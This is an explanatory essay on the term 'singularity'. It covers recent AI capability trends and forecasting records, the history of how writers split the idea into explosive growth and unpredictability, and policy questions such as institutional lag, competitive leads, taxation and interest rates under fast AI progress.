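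### AI capability has broken its earlier trend

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) reported that AI time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach 27 hours. Most of the tasks are software tasks whose answers a program or person can check.

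A doubling every 3.6 months means a tenfold increase each year. Before 2024 the time horizon roughly tripled each year, doubling about every seven and a half months. Epoch AI found that progress on several measures of AI capability clearly sped up around the time in 2024 when companies released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI warns that the speed-up may not extend to tasks whose results are hard to verify, because developers can't train models on them in the same way.

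One change of pace in 2024, followed by steady doubling, makes growth faster but still exponential. Super-exponential growth would need the doubling time to keep falling, and there is little evidence of that. Going from 1 hour to 27 hours in twenty months takes one doubling every 4.2 months on average, so the latest figure of 3.6 months is slightly shorter. But METR changed its tasks over this period, which could explain part of the difference. METR (2026) acknowledged in a February progress report that the original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, and they were becoming too easy.

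A hyperbola fitted to the doubling times of 7.5 months at the start of 2024 and 3.6 months now would go to infinity around the middle of 2029. Its doubling time would fall to 1.8 months by about March 2028. If METR still finds a doubling time near 3.6 months then, a single break in the trend will look like the better description.

METR's other analysis that month, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, used figures that OpenAI had just published. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code, before any further training. METR calculated that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025.

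This break is sharper than the one in time horizons, and more surprising, because standard scaling laws (equations linking loss to computing power and data) imply that improvement should slow down. But the data cover less than a year and come from one company. A single change in slope can't show whether the slope is still steepening. Loss also can't fall below zero, so this measure can't follow a hyperbola to infinity. If AI systems' own research caused the change, it would be early evidence of an intelligence explosion, but a single good discovery by human researchers could produce the same change.

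### Dated forecasts and their outcomes

Forecasters have mostly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and specialists for long-range predictions in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and it checked the early results in 2025. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists had given it 8.6 percent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. It also scored higher than most forecasters had expected on three benchmarks, two of general knowledge or reading and one of mathematics. Across all four questions, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and specialists 24.6 percent.

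The four outcomes share a cause, so the errors in forecasting them are closer to one large mistake than to four. The errors were also all in the same direction. If AI were simply unpredictable, forecasts should have been too high about as often as too low. Forecasters can correct a consistent error, and the specialists' better results suggest that useful information was available in 2022.

Extrapolation produced a similar error. Someone who extended the pre-2024 trend from March 2025 would have expected a time horizon of about six hours by November 2026, less than a quarter of the actual 27 hours. The same trend would have reached 27 hours in early 2028, about sixteen months late. The forecast looks poor when judged by the date and much worse when judged by the level, although both come from the same trend line.

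Some forecasts for 2030 are already partly out of date. Economists in the study by Karger and colleagues gave a 39 percent chance to their slow scenario, in which AI at the end of 2030 handles half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. Models now complete half of METR's 27-hour tasks, four years early. However, METR's tasks are tidier than freelance jobs, and the scenario also covers robots and creative work, so this result doesn't settle which scenario will fit best.

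The largest surprise has been in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, LessWrong, December 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had been resolved. In the previous six months, during a wave of AI results, 32 were resolved. That is more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. A forecast based on the long-run average would have been less than half a problem in six months, which is too low by a factor of almost seventy.

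This is the most extreme kind of break, but the count can't show super-exponential growth because only 68 of the hundred problems remain. At the recent pace, they would all be solved in about thirteen months. If the remaining problems are harder, the pace will probably slow before then, but that wouldn't mean AI had stopped improving.

Forecasts lose accuracy as they extend further into the future, and they lose it faster on some subjects than on others. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders, and accuracy fell faster on topics where expertise gave no advantage at short range. Farmer and Lafond's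 cost forecasts, described earlier, also lost accuracy gradually over twenty years. Neither study found a single distance at which forecasting fails altogether.

Good forecasters in 2022 were badly wrong about AI capability three years ahead. But the record is too short to measure a prediction horizon, since nearly all the questions cover one period of unexpectedly fast progress.

### AI systems as forecasters

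AI may also change how far ahead people can predict. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson (December 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI forecasting bots on questions from May to August 2026 on Metaculus, a forecasting website. The professionals, combined as a team, led the team of bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring of 2026, but it was 20 points a year earlier.

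The bots matched people on questions that were settled within months, a range at which people already forecast fairly well. It is unknown whether bots can also forecast accurately further ahead than people can, and testing this directly would take years. Asking today's models about the past would be quicker, but it is hard to do fairly because their training data may contain the answers.

Bots may improve forecasts somewhat, because a bot can study far more material than a person and can forecast thousands of quantities at once, including ones too obscure for anyone to pay a professional to follow. This should help a great deal where forecasts fail because nobody has put together what is already known, but much less with a chaotic system like the logistic map.

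The tie also affects the argument from superior minds, which concerns what unaided people can predict. But people could ask AI forecasters to predict the decisions of other AI systems. This would work best if the forecasters were about as capable as those systems and people could tell whether to trust them. Even then, faster discovery could reduce how many years ahead people can predict.

### Why capability and output have separated

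In 2026 there is some support for a weak claim that AI progress is unforecastable, but no sign of explosive growth in world output. Output is growing slowly, and forecasters have had little trouble predicting it. The IMF's October forecast for 2026 growth was the same as its April forecast, despite a war in the Middle East and a wave of new AI systems. AI capability is growing much faster and has repeatedly surprised the people who forecast it. None of this tests whether a world with superhuman minds would be unpredictable or grow explosively.

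Slow adoption could explain much of the gap between capability and output. *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an Economist article in The Nightly, reports that generative AI was involved in 5.7 percent of working hours in mid-2025, up from 4.1 percent in late 2024. Only about 13 percent of working-age adults used it every day. If AI had doubled what people produced in those hours, total output would have had a one-time rise of about 6 percent. The real gain per hour is surely smaller. Usage has probably grown since then, but a model that can do a 27-hour task raises output only if people give it such tasks.

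Adoption can even reduce measured productivity at first, because the time and money companies spend on retraining staff and reorganising work show up in the statistics before the benefits do. Economists call this dip and recovery the productivity J-curve, after its shape. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, argued in Fortune (2026) that the United States was already leaving the dip. In the same article, Stephen Brown of Capital Economics pointed out that output in information and communication technology had risen while employment there fell, and concluded that AI was contributing substantially to productivity growth.

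They may be right about that industry, but the national figures don't yet confirm a revival. Brynjolfsson's own Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated labour productivity growth neutral in July, and the 2.1 percent gain over the latest year is unremarkable. Philip Trammell, who works on the tracker, wrote in an earlier edition that there was "still little evidence for a rapid wave of automation" in the macroeconomic data.

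A delay and a permanent bottleneck would look much the same at this stage. If the problem is delay, productivity growth should rise as AI spreads to more working hours, first in the firms and industries that use it most. If essential tasks remain that AI can't do, heavy users should see early gains that level off, however much the models improve. Comparing firms over several years could show which explanation is right well before national output data could.

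Delay also makes national output a poor early warning. If firms take ten years to reorganise around a new technology, AI's effect on output in 2026 mostly reflects what AI could do in the mid-2010s. AI companies can use a better model in their own research within weeks, so an intelligence explosion could be well under way there while national growth still looked normal.

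## How the two claims were mixed up in debate

Ordinary growth figures are slight evidence against the explosive-growth claim, and missed AI forecasts are slight evidence for the weak unforecastability claim. A writer who calls both claims "the singularity" has to treat these findings as conflicting evidence about a single claim. People in the field noticed this problem in the 1990s, and several tried to separate the two meanings.

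### Attempts to separate the meanings

Sandberg had already sorted the idea of a singularity into three versions when Hanson collected commentaries on it in 1998. In the "Transcension", people become something completely different and unknowable. The "Inflexion Point" is when progress stops speeding up and begins to slow. The "Wall", or prediction horizon, is the date after which the world becomes too strange for people today to predict or understand much of it.

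Bostrom's comment for the same collection divided the meanings differently. Tim Tyler quotes his list in *The Singularity is Nonsense*, an essay against using the word. "Verticality" is a point at which technology develops extremely fast. "Superintelligence" is the creation of superhuman AI. "Unpredictability" is a point "beyond which we can predict nothing", except perhaps what follows directly from physics. Bostrom asked what people should say if Verticality and Superintelligence came true but Unpredictability did not: that there was no singularity, or that there was one and Vinge had been wrong about its nature. He called this a purely verbal question, but wanted an answer so that people would stop talking past one another.

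His list separates superhuman AI from the two effects people expect from it, which Vinge's essay had not done. The list is less precise about growth, because "extremely fast" could describe a single jump, a steep exponential or a hyperbola. Ord distinguished curves with a blow-up date from those without one only much later.

In reply, Vinge, who had popularised the word "singularity", called Verticality "just a plausible side effect" of superintelligence. His reason, which Finney (1998) quoted on the Extropians list, was that people are building devices that run simulations faster than brains can, so the change would at least look vertical compared with the human era. By then Vinge had reduced his position to two points, neither of which includes a growth rate, so explosive growth was no longer essential to it.

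Yudkowsky (2007) described three schools of thought, each with a modest "core claim" and a "strong claim". The core claim of the Accelerating Change school is that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, that let us predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive. The Event Horizon school expects minds greater than ours to make the future far stranger than most science fiction, and its strong claim is that the future will be absolutely unpredictable. The Intelligence Explosion school expects smarter minds to make still smarter ones. Its strong claim is that each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction.

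Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another while the strong claims tend to conflict. Someone who extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099 contradicts both other schools. The strong Event Horizon claim rules out any such description, and the strong Intelligence Explosion claim implies that progress will be far ahead of the Moore's law curve by then.

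Yudkowsky's classification is probably the most useful, because it explains how the claims get mixed up. A person can hold all the modest versions at once without contradiction, then slip into the strong version of whichever one suits their argument. The classification isn't neutral, though. Yudkowsky listed himself as an advocate of the Intelligence Explosion, and he required each school to have premises and conclusions, not just a definition. That excluded the Inflexion Point, because nothing seemed to follow from it.

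By 2010, Sandberg had extended his list to nine meanings. He wrote that some may imply others, but that writers often treat things as the same when they are merely likely to happen together. Across these meanings, he also noted disagreement about whether a singularity would happen to one small group or the whole economy, and whether it would take as long as a computation or a historical era. People also disagreed about whether the important thing about it was a single moment, its uniqueness, the process or the long trend.

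In one of his models, machine progress surprises observers without accelerating. Human intelligence stays fixed, and machine intelligence rises at a constant rate from far below it. If people barely notice differences between machines much less intelligent than themselves, progress will seem negligible for a long time and then sudden, as the machines pass through the narrow human range.

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers listed a loose sense of the word, in which ever faster change has unpredictable consequences, and a very strict sense, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. He then used the word only for what he called its core sense, Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not either becomes infinite.

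Chalmers also separated an explosion in intelligence from one in speed, since either could happen without the other. If they happen together, both speed and intelligence can become infinite in a finite time. Suppose each machine designs a successor that is twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent, and the first design takes two years. Infinitely many generations would then fit into four years. Chalmers thought this would truly deserve the name "singularity", but that physical limits would prevent it.

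Chalmers's argument runs from human-level AI to AI smarter than any human, and from there to AI as far beyond us as we are beyond mice. He wanted anyone who rejected the conclusion to say which step failed. In a later reply to 26 commentaries, also called *The Singularity*, he judged that this had partly worked. Of about seven outright sceptics, three engaged with the argument in detail. One of them, the AI researcher Drew McDermott, objected that a series of ever smaller improvements can approach a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions required every improvement to reach some minimum size. McDermott could still doubt that each machine could build the next, but he would then have to give a reason.

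Hanson complained that the conclusion of Chalmers's more precise argument, superintelligence within centuries, was too weak to be significant. Chalmers's loose sense of "singularity" joins the two claims again by making rapid change the cause of unpredictability. It doesn't cover the view that the future will be unpredictable even without rapid change.

*Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Steinhart and colleagues, 2012) treated the singularity as more than one hypothesis. It described a singularity as "an event or phase that will radically change human civilization" before the middle of this century, and distinguished two routes to it: self-improving software and the enhancement of human beings. Amnon Eden had already been asking for more precision. His questions for a conference in Munich (Eden, 2010) included what exactly the hypothesis claims, whether anyone could refute it, and what, if anything,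 is accelerating.

Thorstad, following Eden and colleagues, holds that any singularity hypothesis should name a quantity, claim that its growth will accelerate, and claim that this acceleration will lead to a discontinuity in human history. Naming the quantity is an advance, because software efficiency could grow explosively while output barely moved. But this form doesn't include the claim that the future would be unpredictable. A discontinuity is a large break, and people can sometimes foresee a large break and predict much of what will follow it.

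| Classification | About growth | About what people can know | About something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 1998 | Verticality | Unpredictability | Superintelligence |
| Yudkowsky, 2007 | Accelerating change, intelligence explosion | Event horizon | – |
| Sandberg, 2010 | Accelerating change, self-improving technology, intelligence explosion, complexity disaster, inflexion point, infinite progress | Prediction horizon | Emergence of superintelligence, phase transition |
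| Chalmers, 2010 | Strict sense, core sense | Loose sense, which also involves rapid change | – |
| Eden and colleagues, 2012 | Accelerating growth of a named quantity | – | Discontinuity in history |

### Refuting an infinity that few people predict

Gregory Benford, a physicist and science-fiction writer, opened his 1998 comment by saying that every singularity "can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term". He explained that nothing works perfectly, so glitches and failures of power or support would interrupt any small group breaking away from the rest of humanity.

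Taken literally, a resistive term is an extra term in a growth equation that slows growth as the quantity rises. It would remove the infinity but could leave most of the explosive growth, as in the earlier example of a hyperbola capped at a million times its starting level.

Vinge agreed that his version of a singularity did not imply that anything becomes infinite. He said much the same in his replies to the writer Damien Broderick and to Peter McCluskey. He did disagree with Benford's other objection, that a small group that raced ahead would still have to protect its physical needs from an envious majority. Vinge thought that such a group would soon have its own infrastructure and would not depend much on those who stayed behind.

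Twelve years later, Sandberg reported that the word had led many people to assume that a technological singularity involves a mathematical one and "can hence be ignored as unphysical". Proponents of the idea were partly to blame. Chalmers quotes a 1996 article in which Yudkowsky imagined computing speed doubling after two years, then after one year, six months, three months and so on, and ended the series with the word "Singularity". Readers who took this as a prediction of infinite speed were right. Yudkowsky later marked the article obsolete.

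A better response to an infinity in a model is to ask how far growth would get before something stopped it. Thorstad does this with a model from Bostrom's 2014 book, in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, rises a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. He objects that growth this fast would have to continue across many orders of magnitude, and that nobody has given strong enough reasons to expect this. His objection doesn't depend on infinite intelligence being impossible, so it would be just as relevant if Bostrom had included a ceiling in the model.

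### Treating "unknowable" as the end of the discussion

Believers in the singularity made a different mistake, which Hanson described in 1998. He complained that the word "unknowable" had become "a mental block" that stopped many intelligent people from thinking seriously beyond a certain point. He said many of Vinge's fans regularly rebuked others for trying, and he asked Vinge to rebuke those fans. Vinge reprinted the request in his reply.

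Bostrom thought it unfortunate that some people had made Unpredictability part of the definition of the singularity, because it is a very strong claim. It implies that we cannot know what the world will be like after the singularity, which goes much further than admitting that we know little about it now. Including the claim in the definition lets people accept it without an argument. Someone persuaded that superhuman AI is coming may then conclude that nothing can be known about its effects, merely because both ideas share a name.

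Hanson also cited Sandberg, who had observed that many discussions simply end with the remark that nobody can predict anything about the world after the singularity. Sandberg compared this to a believer saying that something is the will of God. His target was slightly different from Hanson's, however, because he was criticising the Transcension, which he listed separately from the Wall. He considered the Transcension the most dangerous of his three versions because it is so overwhelming and makes people feel helpless.

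Three people who knew the debate well saw the same habit, though their complaints are not fully independent and none of them counted cases. Vinge did not deny it, and answered that he enjoyed speculating about superhumans despite his intuition that they were unknowable. He wrote that such speculation would be "a matter of life and death" if the transition turned out to be slow.

Vinge returned to this difference in 2005. In a "soft takeoff" the transition takes years, and people may disagree about when it began and ended. In a "hard takeoff" it might take less than 100 hours, with no obvious warning, and could well be beyond any rational planning. On this view, how useful foresight is depends on the pace of change as well as on how strange the new minds are, so calling the future "unknowable" leaves out the effect of pace.

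### Dating the event and calling the aftermath opaque

Many writers give a date for the singularity and also say that no one can see past it. According to Chalmers, Vinge's 1993 essay puts the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and the same essay describes the "opaque wall". In *Excerpts from The Spike*, Broderick calls the singularity the place where the future starts to go "completely opaque", and in the next paragraph he asks when it is due. He reports that some fans had formed a "2014 Club", and that Vinge told an audience, with a smile, that the exact day was 13 May 2014.

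A writer can predict when machines will match human brains and still say, without contradiction, that what follows is unpredictable. A trend in computing power may show the date even if nobody can say what the machines will do next. The contradiction begins when the same writer extends the trend past that date to forecast later levels, which was Yudkowsky's complaint about forecasts for 2099.

The trend is also a doubtful guide to the years before the predicted date, because human engineers produced it and machines will be doing a growing share of the engineering in those years. The predicted date will be too late if an intelligence explosion is starting, and it may be too early if ideas are getting harder to find.

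The growth Kurzweil describes is super-exponential, but it has no date at which it becomes infinite. He is still the obvious person to suspect of this mistake, because he is known both for predicting dates and for the word "singularity". In Sandberg's summary of Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns", each stage of evolution or technology supplies better tools for the next, so progress speeds up exponentially. People also put more resources into a technology as it becomes more effective, so the exponential growth rate itself grows exponentially. When one method is exhausted, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, another takes over.

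That is a confident claim about explosive growth. The Kurzweil definition that Tyler quotes also describes growth and its effects, with change becoming so rapid that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". At least in this definition, Kurzweil does not call the transformed life unknowable, so he is not combining a smooth curve with an unpredictable future. His forecasts conflict with Vinge's strong claim, but this is a disagreement between the two men rather than a contradiction in Kurzweil's own view. The confusion arises when a reader takes the date from Kurzweil and the unpredictability from Vinge and assumes that both belong to a single theory.

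Tyler instead objected that Kurzweil's definition doesn't identify any particular event, because technology has already transformed human life irreversibly and will probably do so again.

### Arguments that apply to only one claim

People can mistake evidence against explosive growth for evidence that the future is predictable, and vice versa. The academic critics have mostly avoided this mistake by saying which claim they are testing. Nordhaus, for example, called his subject an "economic singularity" and used economic statistics in all six of his tests. Even if all six had come out negative, they would not have contradicted Vinge's view that the future is unpredictable.

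Hanson's 1998 comment answered the two claims separately. He disputed the idea that smarter minds will improve themselves ever faster, arguing that the easiest improvements come first. Schools teach the most valuable concepts early, and later years of schooling add less. Computers had made engineers far more capable for decades without speeding up Moore's law, because the design problems grew harder too. A single gain in thinking speed would cause a one-time rise in world output, not permanently faster growth. He answered the goldfish comparison with a different argument, the one about general minds.

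Thorstad is equally careful, although the title *Against the singularity hypothesis* could suggest a broader target. The hypothesis he disputes is that artificial agents will increase their own general intelligence until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence. In a footnote he sets aside "weaker economic claims", which he considers highly contentious but worth taking seriously, and refers readers to Nordhaus.

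Even if Thorstad is entirely right, output could still explode. In the growth models, machines of roughly human ability are enough for this if they can do research and build more machines. His argument has some indirect bearing on prediction, because the argument that superior minds would make the future unpredictable depends on such minds existing. But he argues only against a rapid rise to vastly greater intelligence, and machines moderately smarter than people might already be hard to predict.

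Tyler's essay draws a broader conclusion than its arguments support. He argues that exponential growth has no singular point, because the curve looks the same everywhere along it. He separately argues that prediction doesn't fail for everything at one date, because small uncertainties grow into large ones at different speeds for different things. Both arguments are sound as far as they go. But he concludes that there is no such thing as the technological singularity and that "the whole idea is ridiculous". He also believes that an intelligence explosion is already happening, so a reader who remembered only his conclusion would wrongly think he rejected that too.

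### Public use in 2025 and 2026

The best-known recent use of the word comes from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." The event horizon is the image for a future that no one can see, yet Altman went on to make dated forecasts. He expected systems that can work out new insights to arrive in 2026, and he thought robots that do tasks in the real world might come in 2027. The 2026 forecast was right, as that year's wave of AI results in mathematics shows.

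Fortune (2025) took the event horizon to be the point "at which AI begins to improve itself". That reading fits Altman's essay better than the term's meaning in physics does. Altman wrote that current AI tools help researchers build better AI, and he called this a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement. He also described AI revenue paying for more data centres, and robots that might one day build more robots. If AI could do ten years of research in one year, or in one month, progress would obviously be very different. These points all belong to the explosive-growth claim.

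Altman's essay also includes a weak claim that the future is unpredictable. He found it hard even to imagine what people will have discovered by 2035, but he was confident that in the 2030s they will still love their families and swim in lakes. These views are consistent, since Popper thought only that nobody could foresee discoveries, and pleasures like swimming in lakes have lasted through many of them.

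His account of the curve is less consistent. He wrote that the rate of progress will keep accelerating, but also that we are climbing an exponential that "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". An exponential looks like that from every point on it, so it has no horizon that anyone could have passed.

Altman also suggested that because the change follows "one smooth curve", living through it will probably feel "impressive but manageable". This is close to the mistake that the academic critics avoided. A smooth curve has no jumps, but it can still rise very quickly. In the worked example with growth starting at 3 percent, the hyperbola is smooth, yet output rises a hundredfold in six years. Altman also mentioned people's record of adapting to new tools and new kinds of work, which is better evidence, though it comes from much slower changes.

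Research in 2026 has used the word more narrowly, to refer to growth. *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, by Li and colleagues, defines the singularity as the blow-up date of a growth equation. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report the same kind of event "within six years" in a simulation. Stanford's tracker of the "economic singularity" checks economic data for signs of a transformation. Li and colleagues also study how uncertain the blow-up date is, but they treat that uncertainty as a property of the singularity, not as its definition.

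### Dropping the word or keeping it

Many people who take the ideas seriously would prefer a name other than "singularity". Tyler argued that the word suggests something infinite or unique, and that both suggestions are far too strong. He preferred Good's "intelligence explosion". *What is a singularity?* (2014), a post on the physics blog Backreaction, criticises sentences in popular writing that confuse the centre of a black hole with its horizon.

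Brad Templeton, in *We need a better word than "Singularity"*, objected that the path to superhuman intelligence is continuous, with no particular second at which the singularity arrives, so the term is wrong for people who know the mathematics and meaningless to everyone else. This is a little too harsh, since a hyperbola is also continuous before its blow-up date. Templeton suggested the image of a blind corner, which a driver can't see round until he gets there, but admitted that it leaves out the acceleration.

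Other proposed names have similar gaps. McCluskey thought the mathematical associations of "singularity" encouraged people with apocalyptic leanings to expect a sudden jump, and he proposed "the transcendence". Vinge liked this because it doesn't suggest an infinity, but noted its religious associations. Alexander Chislenko, another of the 1998 commentators, preferred "Concept Horizon", because a horizon depends on the observer and moves with them. That name suits the claim that the future can't be forecast, but it doesn't describe explosive growth. A replacement is hard to find because no single image fits both claims.

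AISafety.info, a site that introduces readers to AI safety, says that people have used "singularity" inconsistently and that AI alignment researchers no longer use the word much. They talk about intelligence explosions and takeoffs instead, and they distinguish fast takeoffs from discontinuous ones, since a takeoff can be continuous and still become very fast.

The case for keeping the word is partly practical, since a large literature uses it and a writer can remove most of the ambiguity by defining it. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* calls the confusion regrettable, then defines the word as an unprecedented break in human history that AIs comprehensively more intelligent than humans will trigger, before reviewing other definitions. Chalmers still used the word for a process that stops at physical limits, because speed and intelligence might go so far beyond human levels that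 the name was "not altogether inappropriate".

Sandberg quotes a more substantial argument from work on critical points in population and financial data, according to which singularities don't exist in reality but "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". On this view, a blow-up date is useful because it marks where a model must fail and something else must take over. The terms "explosion" and "takeoff" don't convey that.

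That argument supports only the technical use of "singularity", in which the singularity belongs to an equation the author can identify. In the popular use, no equation has failed, and readers have to guess whether the writer means a rate of growth, a limit of knowledge or the arrival of a machine.

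## What follows if growth becomes explosive

Many policy arguments about the singularity depend only on speed, but they assume different amounts of it. The strongest assumption would be literal growth to infinity in a finite time, which almost nobody expects. Economic growth of 30 percent a year is a far weaker assumption. An even weaker one is that AI progress runs several times faster than now for a few years while the rest of the economy grows normally.

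For most of these arguments, a few years of faster AI progress would be enough. Suppose human researchers alone would make AI improve along some curve A(t), and automated research changes this to A(10t). The shape of the curve stays the same, but each year brings a decade of progress. Ord thinks this would create many of the dangers that people associate with an intelligence explosion.

Even very high estimates of the possible speed are finite. Davidson and colleagues find it conceivable that effective compute could one day double every day or so, about a hundred times the recent pace. They present this rate as a theoretical limit rather than a forecast. They point out that some improvements to a trained model take only a day to make and test, and that the number of fruit flies, and therefore of fruit fly brains, can double in days.

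### Institutions that keep their old pace

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. The first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

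Explosive growth is dangerous because some things, including human thought, conversation and official timetables, would stay slow while technology sped up. If everything sped up equally, the same history would happen faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the mismatch to living through the last century's technological change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, must announce a meeting of its advisers at least 15 days ahead. Its advisers met to discuss Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. If technology advanced ten times as fast as it does now, 15 days would bring as much change as five months do today.

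The lag in AI policy is already large. The time horizons that METR measures double about every 3.6 months. Even if this exponential growth continues without speeding up, they will grow a hundredfold while a legislature spends two years on a law. Legislators who began with today's 27-hour tasks in mind would finish when AI could do tasks that take a person more than a working year.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the wider speed-up because human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while the total cognitive work AI can do grows more than 500 times as fast. Once the two are similar in size, total research effort will grow at close to AI's rate. According to the LessWrong summary of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a century of progress in a decade would still happen without a software feedback loop, and even if computing power stopped growing.

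More research effort doesn't guarantee proportionally more results, because ideas get harder to find and experiments take time. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics and computer science to speed up more than particle physics or drug development. A software regulator would therefore fall behind long before a medicines regulator, which relies on evidence from trials on people.

They recommend building AI tools that help people make decisions, removing rules that make it hard for governments to use AI, and designing institutions for new problems in advance. They argue that not all of these problems can be left to a well-behaved superintelligence, because some will arrive before it does and agreements to share power have to come early. The point about agreements seems right, since a company or state that is already far ahead has little reason to sign one.

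Some delays are also easier to remove than others. A legislature could cut the 15-day notice to two days, but it can't make its members read faster.

### Small leads and large gaps

Suppose one company is always three months ahead of its nearest rival. The more progress is made in three months, the better its software is than the rival's. The table uses the earlier example, in which software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months at the start. On the hyperbola, ε is 0.39 and the blow-up comes after 16.65 months.

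| Path of progress | Leader's efficiency compared with its rival's |
|---|---|
| Steady doubling every 4.5 months | 1.6 times |
| Steady doubling, ten times as fast | 100 times |
| Hyperbola, after 12 months | 3.6 times |
| Hyperbola, after 15 months | 14 times |
| Hyperbola, after 16 months | 84 times |

A single jump to a faster, steady growth rate is enough to turn a small lead into a hundredfold advantage. The advantage can become decisive even if the growth rate then stays constant, though it keeps widening only if the rate keeps rising. Ord fears that such an advantage would encourage a winner-takes-all contest.

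The gap may not last. If progress slows near a physical ceiling, the rival reaches the same ceiling three months later. To gain a permanent advantage, the leader would have to use those months to do something its rivals can't reverse. Davidson and colleagues mention that the heads of the leading project might use AI to stage a coup. The rival may also catch up sooner if it copies the leader's methods or hires its staff, or later if the leader keeps its best systems secret.

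Who gains power depends on which feedback loop drives the explosion. If better software is enough, the explosion would favour whoever already owns the most chips and the best algorithms. Davidson and colleagues expect that to be the United States, and think power could end up with a single company. If better chips are also necessary, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would gain influence because they control parts of the supply chain. An explosion that needs new factories would spread power most widely, and could favour China and the Gulf states, which can expand industry quickly.

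MacAskill and Moorhouse propose spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping advanced AI available to many parties. These measures matter most if software progress can become explosive on its own. They also make misuse more likely, because they give more parties access to dangerous abilities.

### Wages, profits and taxes

The shift of income from workers to owners depends mainly on σ. In the earlier example of a product that needs two tasks, machines did ten times as much of one task as before, while people did the same amount of the other as before. Suppose markets are competitive and workers and owners each start with half the income. If σ is 0.5, the workers' share rises from 50 to 91 percent because their task is now the scarce one. If σ is 2, it falls from 50 to 24 percent. Workers would lose the 91 percent share if machines could later do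 their task too.

This calculation doesn't depend on the growth rate. Nordhaus's projections for capital's share suggest that the same shift could take place over a century in a slowly growing economy. The speed of the shift determines how long workers have to find other work and how long governments have to replace the taxes they now collect on wages.

Fast growth also makes it easier to compensate people. If output grew 30 percent a year, after nine years a tenth of it would exceed all of today's output. The difficulty would be collecting that tenth and deciding who receives it.

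The earlier example of machines that build machines shows how the choice of tax matters. Machines worth $100 produced $50 of goods a year, their owners reinvested half of that output, and the stock of machines grew 20 percent a year after accounting for wear.

| Tax | Revenue in the first year | Growth of the economy | Revenue after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent of everything the machines earn | $10 | 15% | $40 |
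| 40 percent of what the owners set aside to spend on themselves | $10 | 20% | $62 |

Taxing the owners' consumption raises more in the long run than taxing their capital, because it doesn't tax the money they reinvest. This assumes they don't respond by spending less. If they postponed their spending for decades, the tax would raise little in the meantime and their wealth would grow. Someone who worries about the political power of the very rich might therefore prefer a tax on capital, even though it slows growth.

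In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), the economist Basil Halperin described a theoretical ideal for sharing the gains from AI. Governments would tax those who gain in ways that do little damage, and share the money worldwide until an extra dollar was worth the same to everyone. He was surprised by how little work economists had done on a practical version. He thought it might include a universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody, but he had no clearer plan. Sharing the money worldwide looks like the hardest part, because most countries have no power to tax the foreign owners of AI companies.

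People may also start competing for ownership before the technology arrives. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which automation shifts workers' income to those who control AI systems, and each household's control depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. Households therefore rush to save, and they accept poor returns on productive investments because greater wealth will also give them a larger share of the income from AI.

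### What interest rates could reveal

If investors expected explosive growth, they might reveal it through the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation. A standard formula is

r_real = ρ + γg

Here ρ (rho) measures impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption per person, and γ (gamma) measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. If γ is 1, someone who consumes twice as much values an extra dollar half as much. With γ at 1, ρ at 1 percent and g at 2 percent, the real rate is 3 percent. If g rises to 30 percent, the rate rises to 31 percent, or to 61 percent if γ is 2.

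People who expect to be much richer save less, which raises real interest rates. People who expect to die also have little reason to save, so a yearly risk of human extinction raises rates too. *AGI and the EMH* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) used these effects to test whether investors expected transformative AI. Real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low, so either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or investors were badly wrong.

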